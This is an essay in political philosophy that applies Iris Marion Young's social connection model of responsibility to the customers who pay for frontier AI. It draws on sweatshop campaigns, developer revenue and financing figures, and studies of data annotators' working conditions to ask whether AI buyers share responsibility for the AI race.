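# AI Buyers and Iris Marion Young's Social Connection Model of Responsibility

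## What is Young's social connection model of responsibility?

The social connection model of responsibility is a theory in political philosophy about who ought to put right an injustice that has no single culprit. The American philosopher Iris Marion Young (1949–2006) developed it in lectures and essays between 2003 and 2006, and in a book published in 2011, after her death. Young argued that all the people and organisations whose actions contribute to a social process with unjust results share a responsibility to change that process, even if none of them is to blame. Her main example was the clothing trade.

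In the mid-1990s, activists in the United States and Europe began campaigns aimed at people who bought clothes and shoes from well-known brands. They handed out leaflets in front of Gap, Nike and Disney stores saying that much of the stock came from sweatshops. Young writes in *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice* (2004) that most of the workers in these factories are women, many of them young. They work shifts of at least ten hours, six days a week, often for less than the local minimum wage, under rules that may forbid talking or restrict toilet breaks. Those who try to organise a union risk being fired or beaten. The activists asked shoppers to take responsibility for these conditions, and asked the same of universities and city governments, which buy or license clothing in bulk.

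A shopper who takes such a leaflet may think it blames her. She may reply that the women's conditions have nothing to do with her and that the owners and managers should answer for them, since she did not set the women's hours or lock the factory doors, and may not have known about either. Young conceded that this reply is correct on the usual understanding of responsibility. But she pointed out in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005) that if the shopper agrees that the women suffer an injustice, she has agreed that somebody bears responsibility for it. The shopper's own purchase also helps keep the trade going. Many people did find the campaign persuasive. Young took this as a sign that they were already relying on a different idea of responsibility, and she set out to say what it was.

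Much of the difficulty comes from how large retailers buy their stock. Young borrowed an example from the economists Kimberly Elliott and Richard Freeman, who traced how the American retailer J.C. Penney obtained clothes from the Philippines. Penney bought finished goods through an American importer, which passed Penney's specifications to a Philippine exporter. The exporter hired a local contractor, and the contractor organised subcontracting factories, which sent some of the work out to people sewing at home. Altogether, Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, and Disney licensed products in more than 30,000 factories. The wages of the workers at the bottom of these chains often came to less than 6% of the retail price.

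Everyone along such a chain can shift blame to someone else. The factory owner says that he is barely solvent and that a rival will take the order if he raises wages. The exporter is under pressure from the brand, and the brand often has no legal responsibility for what its subcontractors do. The host government needs jobs and foreign currency, and it competes with other poor states to offer low taxes and light regulation. Young did not accept all of these excuses. She wrote that no employer can justify sixteen-hour days or beatings by the need to stay competitive. But she thought the excuses contained enough truth to matter, since punishing a few owners changes little if their replacements face the same incentives.

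### Structural injustice

Young calls what the workers suffer structural injustice. According to her 2011 book, quoted in *Two forms of responsibility* (Beck, 2020), it exists when social processes expose large groups to a "systematic threat of domination or deprivation" while allowing others to dominate or giving them a wide range of opportunities. Deprivation here means lacking what one needs to develop and use one's abilities.

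The case comes from a lecture at the University of Kansas, *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003). Sandy, a single mother of two, has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building to convert it into condominiums. She works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall and spends more than three hours a day commuting by bus. The few flats near the mall cost too much, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She settles for a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from work and spends her savings on a down payment for a car. Then she learns that the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit, which she does not have, and she now faces homelessness.

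The definition begins with social processes because no one did this to Sandy. The landlord sold a building he was entitled to sell, the developer responded to demand from young professionals who wanted to live in the centre, and the letting agent went out of his way to help. Young used "structure" to mean the social positions people occupy, the relations between those positions, and the rules and resources people draw on when they act. It includes the physical results of past decisions, such as where a city once put its railway lines. People who act within a structure also reproduce it, often with results that none of them wanted, which Young called "counter-finalities", a term she took from Jean-Paul Sartre. She distinguished structural injustice both from a wrong that one person does to another and from a state's deliberate repression.

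The phrase "large groups" means that the judgement is about Sandy's position rather than Sandy herself. One could ask whether she should have trained for a better-paid job before having children. Barry and Ferracioli's review essay *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* explains that Young did not deny that such choices had contributed to Sandy's difficulties, but held that they have little bearing on whether there is an injustice. That depends on whether anyone should be in such a vulnerable position.

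Under this definition, a threat is enough for injustice, so Sandy suffers injustice even before she becomes homeless. But the threat has to be systematic. Young contrasted Sandy's trouble with a lightning strike because a shortage of decent, affordable flats is predictable when housing markets work normally and nobody invests in non-profit housing on a large scale.

The threat people face is domination or deprivation. A garment worker may face both if a supervisor controls when she can leave her machine and her wage is too low to live on. Sandy mainly faces deprivation.

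The last clause, about what the same processes do for others, matters because Young did not consider constraint unjust in itself. All social structures constrain people, and the injustice lies in how constraints and opportunities are distributed. The subcontractor scrapes by while the brand at the top of the chain usually makes a large profit, and the demand that prices Sandy out gives wealthier buyers a renovated flat near the centre. Read literally, the definition does not cover a process that leaves everyone equally badly off.

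### The liability model

Young called the usual way of assigning responsibility the liability model. It derives from legal reasoning about guilt and fault. To hold an agent liable, one has to show that the agent's action caused the harm, that the action was voluntary, and that the agent knew enough about the situation. Coercion or excusable ignorance reduces the agent's responsibility and may remove it. When the conditions hold, it is appropriate to blame the agent, and perhaps to punish it or make it pay compensation. The agent can be a company or a government that can be treated as a single agent.

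Strict liability departs from this pattern by making a person liable for a harm he neither intended nor could control, such as when his property accidentally damages his neighbour's. Young still counted it as part of the liability model because it also assigns responsibility to a particular party for something that has already happened, and usually absolves the others.

Young thought the liability model indispensable, and it applies to much of what happens in sweatshops. Owners who break labour law deserve punishment, and campaigners are right to blame officials who look away. But in her view, the model cannot be applied to people who are connected to the harm only through a long series of other people's decisions. For example, nobody can trace a locked fire exit to a particular shopper's purchase.

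Barry and Ferracioli think that Young made the liability model look weaker than it is. In one passage they quote, she held that an agent is liable only if the harm would not have occurred, or would have been smaller, had the agent acted differently. Lawyers widely reject that requirement. Suppose that two people each light a fire big enough to burn down a house, and the fires merge. Both are liable, although the house would have burned without either one of them. Similarly, a factory owner's liability for dangerous conditions does not absolve the companies that press him for faster delivery at ever lower cost. This is a strong objection to Young's treatment of large companies. The shopper is a harder case because each fire was enough to destroy the house, while buying one sweatshirt is not enough to keep a factory open. Including her requires a looser account of contributing to a harm, and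 Barry and Ferracioli reasonably complain that Young never supplied a precise one.

### What sets the social connection model apart

Young's alternative starts from the view that duties of justice arise from taking part in the same social processes. Some philosophers hold instead that people owe justice only to those who live under the same political institutions. Young found this arbitrary, because borders are largely products of power, and people trade and cooperate across them all the time. Others hold that everyone has the same obligations to every human being. She thought this was too demanding and took too little account of how people are actually related.

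Young built on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argues that people have obligations to everyone whose activity they take for granted when they act. Someone looking for cheap clothes takes for granted many decisions to save money, including leaving factories without smoke detectors or sprinklers. The connection exists even if the shopper has never thought about these decisions. Young suggested that the shopper's first responsibility may be to find out more. At a talk in March 2004, which the Carnegie Council summarised in *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice* (2004), a listener asked why Young spoke of social "connection" and not social "relations". She answered that she wanted an abstract word for an objective fact that holds between people who might not want a relationship with each other.

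Five features distinguish the social connection model from liability. First, it does not isolate culprits. In a criminal trial, finding one suspect guilty normally clears the rest, and a legal system has good reason to work that way. In structural injustice, one party's guilt does not relieve others of responsibility. The thugs who beat union organisers are guilty of crimes, and so are the managers who hire them, but the multinational that sells the goods is still responsible, and the people who buy them still bear some responsibility.

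Young also uses the model to judge background conditions. A court looking for a wrong assumes that the normal state of affairs is acceptable and looks for a departure from it, and compensation is supposed to restore that state. In the clothing trade, normal conditions are a large part of the problem. Young mentioned the seasonal rhythm of fashion, the high unemployment that brings several applicants for every bad job, and companies that devote more attention and money to advertising than to the conditions of the people who make their products. Most people contribute to structural injustice by following accepted rules, usually out of habit and for innocent purposes.

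Young's model is mainly forward-looking. People assign liability for events that are over, such as a robbery or an oil spill, to decide who should be punished or compensate the victims. A structural injustice, however, will continue unless somebody intervenes. Young observed that anti-sweatshop activists rarely call for a factory to close, because two more are likely to open somewhere else. The difference between the models is one of emphasis, since punishment can also deter future wrongs, and anyone who hopes to change a social process has to study its history to learn how it works. But Young warned that arguments over fault can distract people from changing the process.

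In Young's model, responsibility is shared, in a sense she took from the philosopher Larry May, who distinguishes shared from collective responsibility. Collective responsibility belongs to a group as a single agent and need not pass down to its members. For example, a corporation may be responsible for a state of affairs although no particular employee is. Each person bears shared responsibility personally, but only in part, because nobody produces the outcome alone and nobody can isolate their own portion. May was largely concerned with harms already done, for instance with people whose attitudes help create a climate in which others commit hate crimes, and he said little about social structures. Young kept his distinction, but for her shared responsibility is above all a task. Each person's share depends on their power, privilege, interest and collective ability.

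Finally, people can discharge this responsibility only through collective action. A shopper who stops buying suspect clothes does not alone change the workers' conditions, and she can hardly withdraw from every unjust process she is part of. But she can join with others, for example in an organised boycott or in pressing a government to act. Young therefore also spoke of "political responsibility". By politics she meant any effort by people to persuade one another and organise to change the conditions they share, whether or not it involves government. Government is often an effective instrument, however. Young cited the Milwaukee Common Council, which voted unanimously in April 2003 to require that the city buy its staff's clothing from manufacturers that met several labour-rights conditions.

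Under Young's model, unusually, victims share the responsibility too. This would be offensive within the liability model, since blaming victims is a familiar way of excusing everybody else, but responsibility in Young's sense carries no blame. Garment workers have the strongest interest in ending sweatshops, and they know things about the factories that no outsider does. Young pointed to research suggesting that monitoring schemes run by employers often fail, or do harm, when workers have no real part in them. Where bosses and police suppress unions, however, workers can do little unless people elsewhere publicise their grievances, send money and put pressure on those who stand in the way. Young also objected in principle to leaving victims out. In the 2004 talk, she said that treating people only as victims is a kind of paternalism, and she preferred to think of outside help as solidarity.

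Young developed this list gradually. In the Kansas lecture of May 2003 and the 2004 article, she spoke mostly of political responsibility and treated collective action as part of sharing a responsibility, not as a separate feature. The fourth item was then discretion, meaning that a responsibility sets a goal and leaves the person to judge how to reach it, whereas a duty prescribes a certain act. By the 2005 essay, she had adopted the name "social connection model", made collective action the fifth feature, and dropped discretion. That essay was a shortened text for a congress, and the full version, *Responsibility and Global Justice*, came out in January 2006. Young died that August, aged 57, as Risse notes in his 2011 review of *Responsibility for Justice*, the posthumous book that brings the essays together and extends them.

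### Responsibility without blame

In all of these texts, Young presented her model as an addition to the liability model. She used the word "supplement" in her 2004 article, and in her 2003 lecture she said plainly that she did not aim to replace or reject the liability model. The two models can apply to the same case and even to the same agent. A factory owner who cheats his workers of their pay is liable for that, and he also shares responsibility with many others for the system in which he competes.

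Young kept blame out of the new model partly for practical reasons. People who feel accused defend themselves by blaming someone else or making excuses. In a structural injustice they can easily do both, because other people are involved and their own choices are limited. Executives or shoe buyers who are told that sweatshops are their fault will become indignant or dismiss the campaign as extreme, and Young thought they would have some right to. If they are told instead that they are among the many people whose actions keep the system going, and that together they could change it, they have less reason to be defensive. Young also worried that blaming those at the top lets too many ordinary people off, as she thought the philosopher Thomas Pogge sometimes did by saying that rich countries "impose" an unjust order on poor ones.

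Barry and Ferracioli answer with the example of the anti-sweatshop movement. Activists publicly blamed Nike, which in their view made it easier to mobilise ordinary citizens. They suspect that severe poverty in general receives less attention partly because it offers no such target. Neither side offers systematic evidence, and the example doesn't settle the whole dispute, but it does count against the idea that blaming a powerful company makes everyone else feel innocent. It is much weaker evidence of how people react when they are blamed themselves, since the people who joined the campaign were mostly Nike's customers and the blame fell on Nike. Young's advice may therefore be sound for addressing shoppers but too cautious for dealing with corporations. Her advice also leaves open how to judge someone who understands her share of the responsibility and ignores it, a gap Martha Nussbaum criticised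 in her foreword to the 2011 book.

Young did not apply her model to artificial intelligence, so the comparison with AI extends her argument and has to be judged on its own merits. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier developers are racing one another, as are the states that want to lead in the technology, and they gain an advantage by building and releasing stronger models sooner. AI buyers are the people, companies and public bodies that pay for the products, such as a student with a monthly subscription or a hospital with a licence for its staff. If they are told that their money helps to sustain a dangerous race, they are likely to take it as the shopper outside the Disney store did, and to give the same answer. They did not start the race and do not want it to end badly, and no one can trace any part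 of its results to a single subscription. The developers can plead, like the factory owner, that a competitor will move ahead if they slow down. One difference is that many AI buyers pay the developer directly, with no chain of contractors like Penney's in between. Another is that the women in the garment factories were already suffering when the leaflets went out, whereas some of the harm that people fear from the AI race is a catastrophe that has not happened and may never happen.

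## How does customers' spending sustain the AI race?

When a student takes out a subscription or a hospital buys a licence, the payment adds to the developer's revenue, and growing revenue persuades investors and lenders to provide much larger sums. The developer spends these on computing power, which it uses to train a stronger model. Rivals that lose customers to that model then have a reason to build a stronger one of their own. Under Young's social connection model, AI buyers are responsible only if they contribute to a process of this kind. The chain is an inference from company accounts and market reports, and the evidence is better for some steps than for others.

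### Who pays

The writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). By his count, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, more than skilled forecasters had expected for the end of the year. Annualised revenue is the income of a recent period scaled up to twelve months. Later company figures roughly agree with Todd's, showing that the two developers together took in about $27 billion between July and September, or $108 billion annualised.

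Anthropic accounts for most of this. It had to publish its results before selling shares to the public in November. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI has told investors that its revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). Outsiders have less to check that figure against, and an earlier revenue figure proved far too high. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. By November the figure was about $50 billion, and Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes the revision partly to different accounting. Google's AI income is harder to separate out because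 the company also builds its models into search, advertising, office software and cloud services.

Most customer spending comes from businesses. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that businesses paying by usage provided about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in first-half revenue (roughly 80%). At OpenAI, which became famous for a consumer chatbot, business customers' share of revenue passed half in the third quarter, earlier than the company had projected.

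Spending is also concentrated among large customers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, cites Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes for prospective shareholders. In the year to September, more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000. More than 1,900 of them spent over $1 million, and about 250 spent over $10 million. Those 250 paid at least about $2.5 billion in total, and each paid more than 41,000 people would pay in a year for $20 monthly subscriptions.

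### From revenue to a stronger model

Part of the revenue pays for research directly. In the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on computing to serve its customers. Money is interchangeable, so no one can trace where a particular customer's dollar went. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash flow for those months at a positive $3.9 billion, so customers' payments were apparently large enough to cover the research.

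Revenue also raises what investors will pay for a share of the company. In September 2025, Anthropic raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, some 36 times its annualised revenue. Announcing the deal, Anthropic (2025) cited exponential growth in customer demand and investors' confidence. Fourteen months later, when it first sold shares to the public, it raised more than $81.3 billion, a record for the initial proceeds of such a sale, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). That valuation was about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Most of the proceeds were for the company rather than earlier shareholders. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before it set the price, Anthropic planned to sell about 97% of the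 shares itself.

These multiples are averages, and an extra dollar of sales may not add $22 to the valuation, so we can't use them to determine the effect of a single subscription. But they help explain how a company with quarterly revenue of $17 billion could raise almost five times that amount in one sale.

Most of the money goes to computing power. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion over roughly the next two decades, nearly all of it to computing and infrastructure. Its commitment to Google's cloud alone is about $121.3 billion. A customer who chooses Anthropic's model over Google's therefore still helps to pay Google.

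Some evidence suggests that such spending buys capability. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, keeps an internal index of how capable its models are. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the index had risen steadily, and one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. DeepMind credited that score to more computing power and organisational investment, and reported no significant speed-up from AI working on its own development. This is a company's explanation of one result, not an experimental finding. The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, placed more emphasis on AI's contribution in an interview reported by The News International in November, calling its help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two accounts are compatible if that help itself takes a great deal of computing power. Even so, money does not reliably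 buy a better product. According to Forlini's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (2026), OpenAI's revenue growth reportedly stalled after the model's poor reception.

Rivals respond because customers react quickly to differences in quality. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a period when its models compared less well with its competitors', though he also mentions claims of a seasonal dip. OpenAI's revenue rebounded in the same quarter as demand for its newer models picked up. A few months are a small sample, and prices were also changing. Anthropic lost about $600 million in revenue between the two quarters to discounts and to price cuts that came with new models. Still, such swings give every developer a commercial reason to offer the best model on the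 market as soon as it can.

The result resembles the fashion seasons that Young counted among the background conditions of sweatshops. In peak season, employers may force garment workers to work at night if an order is late, though no shopper intends this. AI releases follow a similar rhythm. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6, which Blake credits with part of the company's third-quarter growth, to GPT-6.2 by early December. Buyers who switch to the newest model reinforce this rhythm for the innocent reason that they expect it to work better. But while a new coat is no more dangerous than last year's, developers intend each AI model to be more capable than the last, so haste may cut short the testing of a product with hazards nobody has encountered before.

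### Building ahead of demand

AI developers commit to spending revenue before they earn it. In its October prospectus, Anthropic disclosed at least $475 billion in future purchases of cloud computing, much of which it must pay for however little its customers use. Many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. By June, according to Kahn, they had contractually promised about $10.8 billion in future revenue, just over 2% of the cloud commitments. The company told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its obligations. It has been trying to move companies onto multi-year contracts with a minimum spend by offering discounts. Such a contract is worth more to Anthropic than the same amount spent month by month, because Anthropic can plan and borrow against it.

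Corporate demand looked doubtful as recently as June. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies alarmed by their AI bills. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Anthropic's revenue still grew by almost half in the following quarter, so the complaints had not yet turned into a withdrawal of spending.

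Debt also funds much of the build-out. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). The Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this makes problems in one part of the system more likely to spread. Financing is circular when, for instance, a cloud company invests in a developer that spends the money on the same company's cloud. The Bank added that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

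Investors watched customers' spending closely during the autumn. In October, AI shares fell on a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was much lower than people had believed (Wheatley, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, 2026). On December 4, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by nearly 8% after a report that OpenAI was behind its own revenue targets. Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026) also attributes the fall to a report that Nvidia might delay a regulatory filing, so OpenAI's sales cannot explain the whole drop. The PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026). But Anthropic priced its own shares above the proposed range in the middle of this slump,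 so investors were still willing to fund a developer whose sales were growing fast.

### What customers supply besides money

People who use an AI product show its developer where it fails, and the developer can train later models on their conversations if the terms allow it. Free users provide this feedback and data too, not only AI buyers. Large companies commonly have contracts that bar training on their data, so the customers who pay most may supply the least training data. OpenAI also has an advertising business, so people who pay nothing may still bring in money from advertisers.

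AI developers also learn from customers' spending what sells and what to improve next. Blake names coding agents, which write software with little supervision, among the products behind OpenAI's growth in business revenue. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, meaning that its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Demand for AI that can code matters especially to the race because developers can use the same skill to build AI. Mowshowitz thinks AI that improves AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan.

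Respectable customers give a developer legitimacy. In the 2025 funding announcement, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said that customers from Fortune 500 companies to start-ups relied on its models for their most important work. Such statements reassure investors. Governments may also be slower to restrict a product on which hospitals or ministries depend, though this is conjecture. If it is right, a public body's contract can help a developer beyond the revenue it brings. A person who cancels a subscription but keeps using the free version stops paying but still contributes data and popularity.

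### Could developers carry on without current revenue?

There is a serious case that customers matter much less than all this implies. Developers have raised capital well ahead of their needs. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand before the November share sale. At the third quarter's rate of spending, that would last nearly two years without any revenue from customers. OpenAI already relies largely on investors' money. It had an operating loss of about $10.9 billion in the third quarter (GameBusiness.jp, *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引*, 2026), so customers covered less than half of its costs. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, cites the Wall Street Journal's judgement that the company is still far from profitable. Google can pay for research out of its profits from search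 and advertising.

Investors are also betting on products that do not exist yet. A valuation of 22 times annual revenue is hard to justify by current products alone, and an investor who expects AI to take over much of the world's work need not change their mind after a weak quarter. States want AI for defence, intelligence and economic advantage, and they can pay for it out of taxes even if commercial demand collapses.

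Anthropic's cash, however, is weaker evidence for this case than it looks. If the company has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion, it has used up only about $10 billion of its investors' money, and customers have paid for much of what it has done. The reserve would also cover only about a seventh of the $895.4 billion it has promised to spend. OpenAI's losses are better evidence, because they show that a developer can compete for some time without covering its costs. But OpenAI's investors presumably expect customers to cover those costs eventually, and the market's reaction in October suggests what would happen if investors stopped expecting that. The argument about states is the hardest to judge. Governments could replace some of the lost private money, but they would be taking over a build-out companies had planned for a huge commercial market.

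Customers' current spending sustains the AI race by supporting the belief in future spending, on which developers and their lenders have committed hundreds of billions of dollars. On balance, customers as a group do not keep the race going from month to month, because the best-funded developers could probably go on training models for a year or more after a sudden fall in sales. But a lasting fall in demand across the whole market would probably make the race slower and smaller, even if states kept it from ending. A fall confined to one developer, such as a boycott might cause, could move business to its rivals.

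### The competition excuse

Developers make a plea similar to the factory owner's. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. It is willing to have outside evaluators inside the company, but it will adopt the other "Pacing the Frontier" measures only if the rest of the industry does too.

This plea is partly true, as the factory owner's was. Anthropic's growth slowed when its models compared badly with OpenAI's, and a developer that paused alone would presumably lose much more. But a leading developer has far more room to choose than a barely solvent subcontractor. Its counterpart in the clothing trade is the brand at the top of the chain. Anthropic has an enormous reserve, and its founders control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so outside investors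 cannot easily force it to hurry. It is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. If Anthropic slowed down, it might lose its place among the leaders, but it would not quickly go bankrupt.

Young observed that competition is a standard argument for having the state enforce labour standards. When every factory has to meet the same minimum, an employer who wants to treat workers decently need not fear that a less scrupulous one will undersell him. Anthropic's position on pacing follows the same logic and may well be sincere. But a company that says it could act more cautiously under a common rule has a reason to work for that rule. A company worth $1.5 trillion can do a great deal to bring one about, far more than a subcontractor in the Philippines can.

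## Which injustices in the AI industry does the model already describe?

AI buyers contribute to the AI race, but under Young's model they are responsible for changing it only if its results are unjust. Eva Buddeberg's *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the closest published attempt to use the model to look for such results. Buddeberg, a philosopher at the University of Marburg, thinks that debates about AI dwell too much on liability, such as who should pay when a driverless car causes damage. She welcomes laws such as the European Union's AI Act, but argues that everyone is responsible for asking whether the rules themselves are just.

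Her argument combines Young's ideas with those of the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel (1922–2017). Apel held that all people who communicate with one another share a responsibility to discover the problems they face, discuss them, and make sure that somebody works on solving them. He called this co-responsibility. It comes before any particular duty, because people have to notice a problem before they can assign it to anyone. Anyone affected by an action may ask for the reasons behind it and judge them, and there is no fixed authority, such as a court, to which people answer for their co-responsibility.

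Buddeberg finds Young's theory less abstract and more political than Apel's. Apel explains why everyone should take part in the discussion. Young adds justice as a standard and ties responsibility to contributing to a process. Young's theory matters more for AI buyers because Apel's co-responsibility belongs to every human being, whether or not they have paid for AI. Buddeberg addresses people as users and citizens rather than as customers.

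### Data workers and garment workers

Buddeberg's main evidence of injustice concerns data annotators, who label text, images and sound to train AI models. She relies on *Feeding the Machine* (2024), a book by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, and finds its account strikingly similar to Young's descriptions of sweatshops. Annotators, many of them in East Africa and South-East Asia, work long hours under constant surveillance, on very short contracts, for pay at or below subsistence. Buddeberg also mentions harassment and child labour. Because the work needs little equipment, a company can easily move it to another country.

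Buddeberg also sees differences between AI and the clothing industry. Most people in rich countries could buy fewer cheap clothes and still have everything they need, but AI is so widespread that they can hardly avoid it. AI also does good, for example by helping doctors find fatal diseases earlier. The companies that make it are harder to oppose because they have more money than other large corporations and growing control over public debate. She adds that they hide the human labour behind their products, so few users know about it.

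AI is harder for users to avoid than for buyers. A bank's customer has little say over whether the bank uses AI, and an office worker may have to use whatever her employer has licensed. But the bank and the employer chose to pay for AI, and so did a student with a subscription.

Earlier fieldwork by the three researchers who wrote the book, and a colleague, supports most of what Buddeberg says about working conditions. *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023) reports on interviews with 46 workers and managers and visits to three centres in Kenya and Uganda run by Sama, a company that annotates data for other firms and advertises itself as an ethical employer. Sama had calculated that a living wage in Kenya was about $201 a month in 2022, but one worker's payslip showed base pay of about $173. In Uganda, everyone on the lowest pay scale who gave a figure earned less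 than Sama's own benchmark. Managers said that most employees might have yearly contracts, but most workers reported contracts of one or three months. Between projects, people waited "on the bench" without pay, sometimes for months. Software recorded when workers were idle, and those who missed their targets might have to stay an extra hour or come in on Saturday, unpaid.

The same study contains the best evidence on the other side. It cites a three-year randomised trial by MIT researchers, in which people who received training and a job at Sama earned 40% more on average than people who did not. Workers who knew other outsourcing firms considered Sama one of the better employers, and the company made many changes after seeing the preliminary findings. Sama arranged most of the interviews and held them in its own meeting rooms, which would tend to make the accounts more favourable and so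 makes the complaints more credible.

A newer report, *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), suggests that these conditions are widespread. The Aapti Institute wrote it for the German development agency GIZ, drawing on consultations covering South Asia, South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. It describes contracts of less than six months and hourly pay of $1.50 or $2 in some cases. In the Philippines, a whole team may lose its days off when one member misses a target. Moderators who screen violent material suffer from insomnia, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress, and confidentiality agreements discourage them from talking about it. The report takes many of its figures from earlier investigations and includes no wage survey of its own, so it cannot show how common the worst conditions are. The report predicts that human workers will still be needed, because people have to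 check synthetic (computer-generated) data.

A chatbot subscriber's connection to all this depends on the supplier. Sama mainly labels images for computer vision, so many subscribers may have no connection with the centres the researchers visited. But GIZ also cites press reports from 2023 that contractors in the United States earned about $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT, while people in Kenya doing similar work for the same company earned less than $2.

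Young's definition of structural injustice fits these cases well. Workers spend their days under supervisors' control, low and irregular pay puts them at risk of deprivation, and the developers and their customers get a better product. The 40% rise in earnings does not refute this, because it is relative to the other options open to the people who take jobs at Sama. Those options are poor partly because of high youth unemployment, a background condition that Young would also judge.

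However, the trial shows what workers could lose if their clients simply left. In Tech Policy Press' *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, one worker recalls the day an exposé appeared. By around midnight, she says, Meta had emptied the queues that she and her colleagues got their tasks from.

### Pure, avoidable and deliberate injustice

It seems odd to assign the same blameless responsibility to a shopper or subscriber and to a client that can stop the work overnight. Maeve McKeown, a political theorist at the University of Groningen, revised Young's theory to address this. In her chapter of Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), she returns to Sandy, the mother facing homelessness. Young had emphasised that structures exist only through what people do. McKeown replies that the landlord had power over Sandy before either of them did anything, because property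 law, the courts and the police backed him.

McKeown takes her account of power from the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg, who gives the example of a teacher grading a student. The teacher has power over the student only because parents, universities and employers take grades seriously. A powerful agent therefore depends on many other people's cooperation, but has more freedom than they do to decide how to act.

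On this basis, McKeown distinguishes three kinds of structural injustice:

| Kind | Conditions | McKeown's example |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Nobody intends or can foresee the injustice, and no agent has the capacity to remedy it | Possibly climate change |
| Avoidable | The unjust results are foreseeable, and some agents could remedy them but fail to do so | Housing deprivation |
| Deliberate | Powerful agents could remedy the injustice but keep it going because they benefit from it | Sweatshops |

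She doubts that any purely structural injustice exists. Climate change is a candidate only because stopping it may mean replacing an economic system that depends on growth. She classes housing as avoidable because known remedies work. For example, a legal aid programme for poor families in the South Bronx, which ran from 2005 to 2008, prevented eviction in 86% of cases. She classes sweatshops as deliberate because large clothing companies lobby governments and write lax codes of conduct for themselves, which helps keep labour cheap.

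McKeown holds that when an injustice is avoidable or deliberate, the powerful agents bear moral responsibility and it is appropriate to blame them, while ordinary participants bear only political responsibility. *Moral Responsibility and AI Extractivism* (Sharma, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Twente, illustrates the distinction with someone on a low income who buys a cheap outfit for a job interview. She contributes to the sweatshop system unintentionally and under pressure, and she is excused from blame under McKeown's theory.

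Some philosophers object that this is no longer a theory of structural injustice. Jude Browne, who edited the book with McKeown, suggests that an injustice is structural only if nobody can trace it to an agent at fault. Sharma reports similar criticism from others, along with McKeown's answer that structure and intention can both contribute. For example, a clothing company has to compete in a market it did not create, but it also lobbies to shape that market in its favour. This answer is convincing, since Young's two models can already apply to the same agent. McKeown mainly adds that a powerful agent can deserve blame for leaving an unjust system as it is.

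### How others have applied these categories to AI

Sharma's thesis applies McKeown's categories to the materials and labour that go into AI, and classes mining as an avoidable injustice. Data centres need copper, lithium and many other metals, and extracting them pollutes land and displaces communities. In Chile's Atacama Desert, lithium mining depletes the fresh water that Indigenous people depend on. Technology companies do not intend any of this, but campaigners, journalists and the companies' own sustainability reports have documented such harms, and the companies could choose their suppliers more carefully or build fewer data centres.

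Sharma classes data work as a deliberate injustice. Technology companies profit from low wages and keep their distance from the workers by using subcontractors, whom they can blame when something goes wrong. To show that the companies have an alternative, Sharma points to Karya, an Indian non-profit that Microsoft has used. Karya pays data workers well above the minimum wage and limits their hours.

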